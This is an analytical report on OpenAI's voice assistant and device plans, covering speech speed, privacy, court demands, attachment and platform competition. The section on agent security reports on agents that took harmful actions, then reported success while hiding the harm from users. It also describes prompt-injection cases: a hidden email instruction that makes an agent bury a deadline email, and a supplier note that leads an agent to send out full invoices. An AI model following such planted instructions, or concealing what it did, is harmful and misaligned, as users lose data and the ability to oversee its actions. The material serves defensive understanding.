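| Listen to the answer | 183 | 1 min 38 s |

Speaking the request instead of typing it saves about three minutes on a phone and nearly two at a keyboard. Listening to the answer takes 22 seconds longer than reading it. Speaking the request and reading the answer is therefore quickest, at about two and a quarter minutes.

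Typing and reading can be faster when a short question gets a long answer. Someone who types ten words on a keyboard and reads a 300-word answer needs about 87 seconds, while someone who speaks and listens needs about 102. At these rates, speaking a word instead of typing it saves about three quarters of a second, and hearing a word instead of reading it adds less than a tenth of a second. Talking and listening is therefore faster unless the answer is more than about ten times as long as the request.

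These sums leave out the thinking time that Foley and colleagues measured. They also include time for reading every word of the answer. A reader can skip to the hotel prices or look back at a date, but a listener has to wait for the prices and ask to hear the date again.

A faster voice would help. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, found that people understood speech at 270 words a minute as well as at slower rates, though comprehension fell steeply at 315. The same people read silently at 269 words a minute, so listening need not be slower than reading. But people may not enjoy listening at that speed. *A Correlational Study of Listening Rate* describes older experiments in which college students preferred about 175 words a minute and disliked 300.

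The assistant could also give shorter answers aloud. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared the spoken and written replies of four chatbots. Claude's written replies were 2.9 times as long as its spoken ones, and Gemini's and Grok's were 9.2 times as long. GPT's written and spoken replies were almost the same length, at 118 and 113 words. A reply of that length takes well under a minute to hear but is too short for a full travel plan.

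A speaker without a screen would therefore suit requests with short answers and tasks ChatGPT can finish without showing anything. The owner would still need a device with a screen for long answers, which is the kind of device Brockman hopes to move people away from.

### Is typing better for thinking and editing?

Forlini, who reported Brockman's New York remarks on voice, sees his point about hunching over tiny screens but doubts that voice can fully replace typing. She thinks in-depth editing, code reviews, research and prompting an AI would be very difficult by voice alone, and that writing sometimes makes it easier to think through a problem.

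Evidence from a programming course partly supports her. In *Say What?*, Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues (2026) studied 919 students at the University of Auckland who had to describe small programs in plain English so that an AI could write the code. The students could type their descriptions or speak them and edit the transcript before sending it.

On one problem, 52% of typed descriptions produced working code on the first attempt, compared with 35% of spoken descriptions that students sent unedited. On another, the figures were 58% and 38%. A third showed no clear difference. Students who edited their transcripts did not do significantly worse than those who typed, but only about 30 students edited them on each problem, too few to rule out a moderate gap.

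One student said the limit was "my thought speed" rather than typing speed. This student could work out an idea and revise earlier parts of the sentence while typing, but needed a plan before speaking. Another student found it easier to put ideas into words by talking.

The results are not a fair test of GPT-Live. Students chose whether to speak or type, so those who spoke may have differed from those who typed. The software also used an older OpenAI transcription model, without telling it to expect programming terms. It treated each recording as a finished message, so students could not correct themselves partway through as they could with GPT-Live.

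Speech can also draw out details that people would not bother to type. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), an AI interviewed people by voice or text, and those who spoke used about twice as many words as those who typed. Typed answers got noticeably shorter after about ten exchanges, a sign that people were getting tired. But the people who typed elaborated more deeply, and many respondents preferred text even though it took more effort.

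A participant in *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026) said that texting "forces me to say less of what I want". A rambling request that mentions a cousin is more useful to an agent planning a trip than a neat one that leaves him out. Extra words matter less than they would in an email, because the AI can pick out the important parts.

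The case for voice is weaker for editing. Someone who wants to move a comma or rename a variable can point to it with a mouse, but by voice they first have to describe where it is. Brockman could reply that fewer people will make these edits once agents write most of the text and code. But people would still have to check the work, and they need to see a contract or a 500-line program to review it.

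### Accents, noise and disability

Ruan's and Foley's teams both ran their experiments in quiet rooms, so their speeds are close to the best that speech could achieve at the time. Even so, three of Foley's 28 participants had occasional trouble because of accents or speech impediments. In the Auckland course, 17 students gave their non-native English as a reason to type, and 15 of them worried that the software would not recognize their accent. Others complained about background noise or had no working microphone.

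Better speech models should reduce these problems, and some people already find talking easier than typing. A participant in the design study pointed out that someone who speaks a language fluently may still find it hard to type. Several Mandarin speakers in Ruan's study liked speech because they did not have to work out how to spell each sound in Roman letters.

Speaking can also be easier on people's hands than typing. Foley's participants rated speech as much less physically demanding, which fits Brockman's remark about carpal tunnel syndrome. A good voice assistant could make a computer usable for someone who cannot use a keyboard. But a device that works only by voice would exclude people who cannot speak clearly or hear its answers. Both groups would need a screen or a connected phone.

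### Who else is listening?

The hardest obstacle to overcome may be embarrassment about speaking in front of other people, which more accurate speech recognition would not fix. Several of Foley's participants said they would feel awkward or embarrassed talking to a phone in public, and a few were uncomfortable even in a private room with only the experimenter there.

Offices have the same problem. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures has fitted four desks with microphones for a dictation program called Wispr Flow. The firm told Forlini that some of its investors believe typing slows them down but sometimes "feel a bit awkward" using the program in an open-plan office. Wispr designed the program to understand whispering, which it considers necessary when a colleague is a foot away and the subject may be sensitive. Forlini thought whispering to a computer might be even stranger, "borderline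 creepy".

Brockman told Stern about another solution, a microphone called a "beak" that covers the mouth and is sold on Amazon. He said some office workers now wear one. He doesn't use one himself, but took this as a sign of demand for voice.

He is right that nobody would wear a beak unless they badly wanted to dictate. But the beak is also a sign that dictation suits shared offices poorly, since people can type beside colleagues without covering their faces. Ten people dictating at normal volume in one room would disturb each other and might confuse each other's software.

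Talking in a private office or a car avoids most of these problems, and voice is even more useful in a kitchen, where the cook's hands are busy. A home speaker is therefore a sensible first product for a company that believes people will talk to computers. Its success would not show that people want to do so at work, where many of them do most of their typing.

### How many people use voice now?

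Most people still type when they can easily do either. In the second half of 2025, the Auckland students had a microphone button beside the text box in their course. Of the 919 students, 88.5% only typed, 4.8% only spoke and 6.7% tried both. Many of those who didn't use the button saw no need for it because they could already solve the problems by typing. The tasks were short and the students were often around other people, so the share who speak could be higher among people using ChatGPT in a car.

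The figures for dictation software are much more impressive but harder to interpret. Forlini, citing the news outlet Upstarts Media, writes that 450 of the Fortune 500 companies use Wispr and that its revenue grew by 150% each quarter for a year. A company could count as a user even if only a handful of its employees use the program. That growth rate would multiply revenue by about 39 in a year, which is much easier for a business that starts small. Menlo's four desks are also weak evidence about ordinary offices, because the firm invests in AI companies, including Anthropic.

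Cost is becoming less of a barrier. Voice usually takes more computing than text, but in July OpenAI told Axios that running the models had become cheap enough to offer the new voice to free users.

Many more people can therefore try it, though they may not make it a habit. Of Foley's 28 participants, 19 had never used dictation or had tried it only once or twice. When Brockman told Stern that most interaction would move to voice, he didn't say how many of ChatGPT's nearly one billion weekly users already talk to it.

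## Can people trust an assistant that hears, sees and acts for them?

People can reasonably trust an assistant like this with small tasks they can undo. Trusting it with a household's conversations or a bank account is harder to justify, because OpenAI has not yet given ordinary users a way to check what happens to their data, and people who approve an agent's actions one by one miss many of the bad ones.

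Stern built her interview around this problem. According to 智东西's translation, she opened by telling viewers that one of her main questions was why people should hand all of this over to OpenAI. In her description of the video, she asks whether anything else matters if the company can't keep its users' trust. She gave the subject more than six of the interview's 21 minutes, about four times as long as she gave the devices.

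### What Brockman told Stern about trust

Stern asked about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brockman called it a wake-up call, according to Video Highlight's notes on the interview. In September he conceded that OpenAI could perhaps have strengthened its defenses a few months earlier, 卜 reports.

According to the notes, Brockman acknowledged that distrust was growing amid the wider backlash against AI, and said that to win people back, companies had to be open about what they do. Openness helps only if outsiders can check what a company tells them, which they can't do in the last case Stern raised.

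She questioned the privacy of ChatGPT's incognito mode, which OpenAI calls temporary chat. Brockman answered that OpenAI had to keep earning trust. He said it was developing cryptographic data protection that others could audit and verify, and would publish more in the coming weeks.

Temporary chats are less private than the word "incognito" suggests. In its help article *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says it keeps these chats out of the user's history, creates no memories from them and does not train its models on them. But it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. A temporary chat can also use existing memories and connected services unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message. If the chat sends information to another company's service, that company can keep it longer under its own rules.

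A user has to take all of this on trust, because a deleted chat and a hidden one look the same from outside.

### Has OpenAI delivered the check he promised?

Ordinary encryption would not be enough, because it can protect a message in transit or in storage, but a model has to read the message to answer it. AI News notes that OpenAI is one end of the conversation, and that features such as long-term memory also need access to what users have written.

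One solution is to run the model in a sealed part of a computer that even the operator can't look into. The hardware signs a statement of which software it is running, and the user's phone sends the message only if that software is on a published list. Apple already does this for some of its AI features. The signature proves only which program is running, so outside experts still have to inspect the program to confirm that it deletes what it should.

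OpenAI had made similar promises before. In August 2025, Altman told reporters that the company was "very serious" about encryption and would probably start with temporary chats, but had no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). Three months later, OpenAI put client-side encryption on its long-term roadmap. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the company as saying this would make private conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". Under the plan, automated systems could still pass serious dangers, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers.

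On 19 August 2026, three weeks after the Stern interview, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system looks for misuse that becomes visible only across several requests, such as repeated attempts to get around a safeguard, without letting OpenAI's staff read the requests. The customer either stores the content on its own computers or leaves it with OpenAI, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the software finds a problem, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the alert but none of the text.

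This resembles what Brockman described, though OpenAI did not connect the two. It is also for businesses that use OpenAI's models through the API under a special agreement, while Stern had asked about a button in the ordinary ChatGPT app. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that nobody outside OpenAI could check the central claim until the company published a technical paper, planned for September. In November, OpenAI's help article on temporary chats still described no way for users to verify anything.

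Another story in September showed why a check would be useful. The news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI had paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*. Companies often have people review samples of what users write, but many users don't expect it and can't find out whether a reviewer has seen their messages.

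OpenAI also promises in *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* that it never sells users' data and does not share conversations with advertisers. Employees, contractors or a court could still read those conversations without OpenAI breaking either promise.

### What would a speaker in the kitchen record?

People choose what to tell ChatGPT when they type. Bloomberg and others have described a speaker with a camera and perhaps an always-on microphone, which would collect much that nobody chose to share. It could pick up an argument in the next room, the labels on medicine bottles, the hours when the house is empty and children's voices.

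Visitors are in a worse position than the owner. A friend who mentions over dinner that she is looking for a new job has not accepted OpenAI's terms and may not know what the metal speaker on the counter does. California and several other states make it illegal to record a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees. A light that comes on when the speaker is listening would help if guests knew what it meant.

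The effect on privacy depends mostly on what the speaker keeps. It could process sound on its own chip and discard everything that wasn't a request, send short clips to a data center, or turn what it hears into written notes for the assistant's memory. Notes take up almost no space and can outlast the recording. If the speaker deleted the audio of the dinner conversation but saved a note that the friend wants to leave her employer, the deletion would do little to protect her privacy. OpenAI has not announced the speaker, so it has given no rules for what the device would keep or send.

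Altman expects owners to come to trust the device, which Fortune (2025) compared to the Friend necklace, an AI pendant that listens to its wearer. After months of use, owners would know whether the speaker gives useful reminders, but not who can read its notes. Trust gained through use therefore can't replace the verification that Brockman promised.

### What can courts and police demand?

A company can keep its promise to delete data only if the law allows it. In May 2025, during a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted. VentureBeat reported that the order covered temporary chats as well as deleted ones, and that users were angry to learn of it. OpenAI appealed and eventually regained the right to delete chats.

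The newspaper then wanted to search the conversations for people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall. According to OpenAI, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and later 20 million, most from people with no connection to the dispute. OpenAI objected that this disregarded their privacy, but the court ordered it to hand over the 20 million with identifying details removed. It would be much harder to disguise a year of notes about one family's kitchen than to remove names from a chat about a recipe.

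The same case also suggests that the best protection is to avoid storing data. OpenAI explained at the time that the order didn't affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because the company had never stored their prompts or answers. Because a court can't demand recordings that don't exist, a speaker that discarded nearly everything it heard would protect its owner better than one that kept everything under a strict privacy policy, though it would also remember less.

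Police requests were still rare in the summer of 2025. Altman said they numbered in the double digits per year, according to AI News, and predicted that one major case could change the debate. Conversations with an AI currently lack the legal protection of those with a doctor or lawyer, and he wants them to have some of it.

A home speaker would probably attract more requests for data, because it might have recorded a crime. After a man died at a house in Arkansas in 2015, police asked Amazon for recordings from an Echo speaker there. Amazon resisted until the suspect agreed to release them. The Echo, a much simpler device, records only after its wake word, so there was little to find. A speaker with a camera and a memory of the whole evening would provide far better evidence, for the defense as well as the prosecution.

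### How can a stranger hijack an agent?

Besides giving bad advice, an assistant that reads email and uses accounts can follow a stranger's orders. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text the assistant will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The assistant should treat this text as information, but its language model receives it in the same stream as the user's request and can follow the hidden instructions as if the user had written them.

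In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example relevant to personal assistants. A user asks an agent to summarize urgent email. One message, disguised as marketing, contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent follows them and produces a summary that looks normal, so the user misses the deadline and never learns that anyone interfered.

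The researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British and US government institutes, ran a public competition to measure how often such attacks work. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 situations. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all situations, also hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

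These figures overstate the danger of any single email, because the attackers could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger sending an email would usually have neither advantage. The models also date from late 2025, and most ran without step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped them, so the results don't show how well GPT-6 Astra would resist such attacks.

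But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a hundred different attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. More intelligent models may not solve the problem either, since Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks.

An agent can also do harm when nobody has attacked it. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which a fact about a person makes an otherwise ordinary action harmful. For example, an agent ordering food for a party might need to remember an allergy that a guest mentioned by email.

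When the researchers asked them directly, agents that reasoned before acting said they should stop in 90 to 97% of the harmful tasks. But in the actual runs, they often noticed the conflict and confirmed the action anyway, and some then reported success without telling the user about it. Agents that did not reason first almost never mentioned the crucial fact.

Agents answered "stop" in 29 to 45% of harmful tasks when the relevant fact was on the page in front of them, but in only 2 to 14% when they had read it several screens earlier in an email. A Jarvis-like assistant also reads in one program and acts in another.

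### Does approving each step protect the user?

OpenAI usually addresses this concern by leaving the final decision to a person. ChatGPT Work waits for its user to "approve important actions", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). Brockman's picture of people approving proposals over morning coffee depends on the same safeguard, which works only if they can recognize a bad proposal.

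In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can trust an assistant that acts for them. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the full invoices.

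The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and divided the volunteers equally among four kinds of approval screen. People who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 33%. The fourth screen combined the same facts as the log into a statement of what the action would do, for instance that the attachment came from the raw invoices. People who saw this screen approved 24% of the harmful requests.

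Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens was small enough to be due to chance. The better screens also took about twice as long to read as the conventional prompt, and people refused slightly more of the harmless requests with them.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean at home. Assume an assistant proposes 40 actions a day, or 280 a week, and that 1% of them are wrong. The daily count and error rate are invented, and a real assistant could do better or worse. The approval rates and times come from the study.

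| In one week | No approval | Conventional prompt | Best screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions carried out | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Correct actions refused | 0 | 23 | 39 |
| Time spent approving | None | 1 h 16 min | 2 h 35 min |

With the best screen, the user prevents about two wrong actions a week, but spends two and a half hours on it and makes 39 needless refusals. Few people would keep that up. The table probably also overstates how many wrong actions users would catch, because half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful. Someone who has approved 99 good actions in a row is likely to look less closely at the hundredth.

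Programmers, who have used agents longest, already behave this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, people had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of permission prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information for them to decide. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain anything.

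A speaker without a screen would make approval even weaker. It can ask, "Shall I send the report to the auditor?", but that is close to the conventional prompt that did worst in the experiment. To show the file's history, it would have to use the owner's phone.

Fewer, better-timed checks should help. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirming a long task only at the end with confirming it at chosen points along the way. The 48 participants finished about 14% faster with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them, since they could catch a mistake before the agent built on it. In the example above, checking only the five riskiest actions a day on the best screen would take 19 minutes a week. The other 35 would go through unchecked, so they should be reversible, such as drafting an email rather than sending it.

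On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that handle jobs such as scheduling, travel and budgeting. Altman introduced them as a helper "inspired by the cool versions of what we all watched in movies", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Dots come closer than Scheduled Tasks to the agent Brockman had described to Stern, because they keep looking for ways to help after the user has given them a goal.

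OpenAI says in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) that each dot has its own computer and can use only the apps its user connects. Users can write rules for what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts.

The big advantage of an automatic check over a person is that it doesn't get bored. Hossain and colleagues also built one, which traced where each file had come from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions or that it couldn't assess. In a test with planted attacks and clear instructions, it cut the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out from 43% to 5%. The result is little evidence of how well OpenAI's own check works, but it does suggest that software should do most of the checking, leaving people to judge the few cases where the right answer depends on what they want.

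### Will people grow too attached to it?

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed the old model that the company quickly brought it back. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had not expected the reaction and said it changed how OpenAI would retire models in future, according to *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*. Those users had mostly typed to GPT-4o, and people could become more attached to a device that says "mhmm", remembers details such as breakfast and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, is meant to feel alive.

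The evidence on whether this harms people is mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did. The benefit recurred each day over a week. A speaker that talks back might comfort someone who lives alone.

A longer experiment gives more reason for caution. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on any subject they chose.

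People who used voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. The experiment therefore does not support the fear that a warmer voice makes people more dependent. The clearest pattern was that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day, whichever version they had, ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialized less with others.

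The researchers did not control how long people talked, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as much as a cause. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants averaged only a little over five minutes a day, with a voice that spoke only after they had finished. Nobody can safely extrapolate from these results to a companion that people live with at home for years.

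When Brockman defended the "mhmm" to Stern, he said that AI's most important aim was to free people's time for real communication with each other, and that he regarded AI as a different kind of thing. OpenAI could test whether its speakers achieve that aim before it sells millions of them, by giving them to some households and not others and recording how much time people in each group spend with friends.

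## Why would OpenAI make its own devices when phones already run ChatGPT?

Apple and Google control what ChatGPT can hear, see and do on a phone, and they keep several of the most useful abilities for their own assistants. A speaker made by OpenAI would remove their limits on what ChatGPT can hear and see. It would help much less with the messages and apps on its owner's phone, which ChatGPT could still use only as far as Apple or Google allowed.

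These restrictions are a stronger reason to build new hardware than the general argument Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes from Altman, that today's computers came from a world without AI.

### What can ChatGPT do on an iPhone?

A cook with flour on both hands can start Siri from across the kitchen by saying "Hey Siri." ChatGPT can't listen for its own wake phrase, so the cook has to open the app, or ask Siri to open it, before talking to it.

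Apple lets people start another company's voice assistant by holding the iPhone's side button, but only in Japan. The owner must have a Japanese account and be in the country, according to Apple's *Launching your voice-based conversational app from the side button of iPhone*. The button also has to open the assistant's app on the screen. The blogger Michael Tsai inferred in *iOS 26.2* that recording would start only after the app opened, so people might not be able to press the button and speak immediately, as they can with Siri.

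An iPhone app can keep listening in the background once a voice conversation has begun, but it generally can't start recording from there. ChatGPT could therefore follow an hour-long conversation from a pocket, but it couldn't start listening when someone asked it a question.

The camera rules are stricter. Agora, a software company, tells customers in *Why is the audio and video capture invalid* that their apps can keep capturing sound in the background, but not video. Stream, which sells video-calling tools, describes an exception for video-calling apps. For ChatGPT to watch a sauce thicken, the cook would normally have to prop up the phone and leave the app open.

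The biggest difference is access to other apps. In July, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported that a test version of iOS 27, the iPhone's new operating system, let Apple's assistant get information from other companies' apps. ChatGPT can search Gmail through a plugin, but if a friend texts a restaurant's address, the phone's owner has to copy it into ChatGPT.

Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, found that people could switch between the two in the new Siri app. But Siri is the default, and Apple chose Google's Gemini as the basis for its new features, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026). On 14 September, the day Apple released iOS 27, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported that the iOS 27 code could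 let Anthropic's Claude appear in Siri as ChatGPT does. OpenAI would then be one of several suppliers on the iPhone, and Apple is also suing OpenAI.

### What will change in Europe?

The European Union is trying to open up both phone systems through the Digital Markets Act, a law that makes the largest technology companies give rivals access to important features. On 16 July 2026, a week before Brockman's New York briefing, the European Commission ordered Google to share 11 Android features with other AI assistants.

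The Commission's explanation, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, describes many of these features as "almost exclusively available to Gemini". One is screen automation, which lets Gemini open a shopping list in a hidden window, read it, then order each item in a supermarket's app while the owner does something else. Another lets an assistant offer help unasked, for example by showing a flight number when the owner's partner asks about it in a message. Google must also share live data from the microphone and camera, and let other assistants work in the background on the same terms as its own apps.

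Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of these changes, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. If OpenAI's first device ships in spring 2027, it will reach buyers before ChatGPT benefits from the new rules on phones. The order covers only the EU, so ChatGPT's American users will benefit only if Google chooses to extend the changes to them.

Google strongly opposes the order and warns that giving outside apps such deep access risks a security catastrophe, according to Android Authority. An instruction hidden in an email can indeed hijack an agent, but it can hijack Gemini too, so the risk is a reason to check every assistant. The Commission let Google require certification for five of the features, including screen automation and unprompted suggestions. All five are among the features a Jarvis would need most. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a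 legal analysis on a Wolters Kluwer blog, objects that allowing certification gives Google back some of the discretion that an earlier draft had removed.

Apple has responded by withholding its new assistant from European iPhones and iPads. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argues that regulators would force it to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and act in any app without proper safeguards. Apple offered to build an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would give other assistants the same abilities as Siri over 18 months, but the Commission refused. A Commission spokesman replied that the decision to withhold Siri was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to Newsday. For now, European iPhone owners have neither the new Siri nor a version of ChatGPT with equivalent access.

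### What would OpenAI's own device solve?

If OpenAI made its own speaker, it would decide when the microphone and camera work, which phrase (if any) wakes the assistant, and how much runs in the background. The cook could just start talking. OpenAI would also have a direct relationship with its customers, which Apple couldn't weaken by promoting a different chatbot.

Even with its own devices, OpenAI would still need access to other companies' apps. The Chinese technology site TMTPost argues in *OpenAI为什么造耳机* (2026) that OpenAI lacks an operating system, and that an OpenAI earpiece would need access to calendars, contacts and messaging apps that Apple and Google control. A speaker would also need access to the phone's messaging app to carry out a request such as "Text Maria that I'm running late".

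OpenAI can partly get around this by working outside the phone. An agent in the cloud can order groceries on a supermarket's website, and computer use can reach programs on a laptop that is switched on. A message that exists only on the phone is harder to reach. An OpenAI phone would solve that, which may be why the company is reportedly developing one. But buyers would have to give up their iPhone or a familiar Android phone.

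### Why put ChatGPT in other companies' glasses?

In New York, Brockman also talked about connecting other companies' devices to OpenAI's API. According to IT之家, he called this an important use for the API and said anyone could use it once it opened. OpenAI would not have to design, make or repair those devices, and it could learn whether people want ChatGPT in a pair of glasses before making its own.

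The plan was at a very early stage in July. InternetUA reported that Google was preparing to build Gemini into glasses that run Android XR, Google's operating system for glasses and headsets, and that OpenAI had no similar direct connection. Some glasses already used OpenAI's models, but through indirect methods that worked less well.

OpenAI opened GPT-Live's voice model to developers in September, so a glasses company can now build an assistant that listens while it talks. But the single interface Brockman wants on every device would also need access to the owner's memories and connected accounts. Without that access, the assistant could talk about Toronto but would have no record of the owner's flight there tonight.

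A camera would make a big difference. Someone looking at a menu in Japanese could ask "Which of these has no fish?" without taking out a phone, and someone repairing a bicycle could ask where a part goes. A camera in glasses captures roughly what the wearer sees, while one in a speaker captures only the room it is in. The glasses also record everyone the wearer meets. Altman finds it "very uncomfortable" to talk to people in camera glasses, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says camera-equipped smart glasses make him ‘very uncomfortable’*. Even so, OpenAI is reportedly making a speaker with a camera.

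OpenAI's own devices could complement ChatGPT on other companies' devices, because each device would make a ChatGPT account more useful. Someone might ask OpenAI's kitchen speaker to plan a walk and then get directions from another company's glasses.

OpenAI's own devices also put it in competition with its partners. A glasses maker that adopts ChatGPT sends its customers to a company that may later sell glasses. If OpenAI kept the best features for its own speaker, partners could leave, or complain about it much as OpenAI might complain about Google. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that companies such as Microsoft want to keep the customer's information and switch between AI models. A glasses maker could do the same, which gives OpenAI a reason to have at least one popular device of its own.

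### Why did the Humane AI Pin fail?

Humane promised a replacement for the smartphone. Its AI Pin, which went on sale in April 2024, was a small square device that attached magnetically to clothing. The wearer spoke to it or tapped it, and it answered aloud or projected text onto their palm with a laser. It had a camera and its own mobile connection. It cost $699, plus $24 a month for the service and a separate phone number.

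Reviewers found the pin slow and prone to overheating. Its battery ran down quickly, sunlight washed out the projected text, and at launch it couldn't set a timer. It often gave wrong answers. Owners still needed a phone for maps, photos, banking and most messages.

Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year. The Verge reported in August 2024 that it had shipped about 10,000, and that customers returned more pins than they bought between May and August. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of the company's assets, including its software and patents, for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. HP did not want the pin, and Humane switched off its servers ten days after the announcement, leaving most owners with a $699 pin that could no longer answer questions.

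Poor engineering made Humane's pin unpleasant to use, but the bigger problem was asking people to give up their phones for a device that did only a few things, and did them badly. Humane had also cut the pin off from the phone's apps, so it would have struggled with everyday jobs even if it had run fast and stayed cool.

The Rabbit R1, an orange pocket device also from 2024, was hard to justify for different reasons. It had a small screen and cost $199 with no subscription. Rabbit said its AI would learn to operate apps for people, but at launch it worked with only a handful of services, including Uber and Spotify. TMTPost blames slow responses and features that mostly duplicated phone apps. Rabbit still sold around 100,000 devices, roughly ten times as many as Humane, so many people were curious enough to try an AI gadget at a lower price.

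*OpenAI's Ambitions Just Became Crystal Clear* recounts that Ive called these early AI devices "very poor products" in a Bloomberg interview. Some of their faults would be easier to avoid now. GPT-Live answers faster than the pin did, and computer use has made Rabbit's promise far more realistic. A home speaker also has room for a larger battery and doesn't have to replace a phone. But Rabbit's problem remains, because buyers will want to know what the speaker does that a phone on the kitchen counter can't.

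### How strong are OpenAI's rivals?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple can all add a better assistant to devices that people already own. The companies reported the figures in the table themselves, except for Android's, which comes from TMTPost. The figures measure different things, and many people who own these devices rarely use the assistant.

| Company | Assistant | Main devices | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
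| Amazon | Alexa+ | Echo speakers and displays | More than 600 million Alexa devices sold by early 2025 |
| Google | Gemini | Android phones, home speakers | More than 3 billion Android devices in use each month |
| Meta | Meta AI | Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses | More than 7 million glasses sold in 2025 |
| Apple | Siri AI | iPhones, AirPods, HomePods | More than 2.5 billion devices of all kinds in use in January 2026 |
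| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Codex Micro keypad | Nearly 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users |

Google is probably OpenAI's most dangerous rival, because it has a capable AI model, a phone operating system and a speaker. In June 2026 it released a Google Home speaker built for Gemini. The announced price was $100, a third or less of what Bloomberg reported for OpenAI's speaker. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the early reviews as mixed. Critics liked the more natural conversation, although the best version required a subscription, but complained that the speaker ignored some questions and got confused. OpenAI could still win buyers, but its speaker would have to work much better than Google's to justify the higher price.

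Amazon's problem is almost the reverse of OpenAI's. It has sold an enormous number of speakers, but for years their owners have used them mainly for music, timers and the weather. Alexa+, which can hold a conversation and carry out tasks, gives Amazon a chance to change those habits without selling new hardware.

Meta's glasses are the best evidence that people will buy a new kind of AI device. They look like ordinary glasses and work as headphones and a camera even when the assistant gets something wrong, whereas the Humane pin had little to offer without its AI. In January 2026, Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said that companies were shipping about 10 million pairs of AI glasses a year and could reach 100 million a year in 2026 or 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). His forecast may be optimistic, because Qualcomm sells chips for such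 glasses and a tenfold rise in two years would be extraordinary.

Apple was late with a capable assistant, but since September it has been able to offer one to owners of recent iPhones outside the EU. Many of them already wear AirPods, so they can talk to the assistant on a walk without buying anything from OpenAI.

### Is a billion users enough of an advantage?

Unlike Humane and Rabbit, OpenAI starts with a product that an enormous number of people already use. Brockman told Stratechery that perhaps a third of Americans use ChatGPT every week. If 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide bought a speaker, OpenAI would sell nearly 10 million. To reach Altman's target of 100 million devices, it would have to persuade more than one user in ten to buy one.

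Not all of those users are likely to buy a device. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week, or roughly 15% of the total, use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, according to TMTPost. Some of them only dictate text they could have typed. Brockman also conceded to Stratechery that people who use ChatGPT in place of a search engine may not notice when the models get smarter. Those people would have little reason to pay $300 for a speaker that can plan a trip or run errands.

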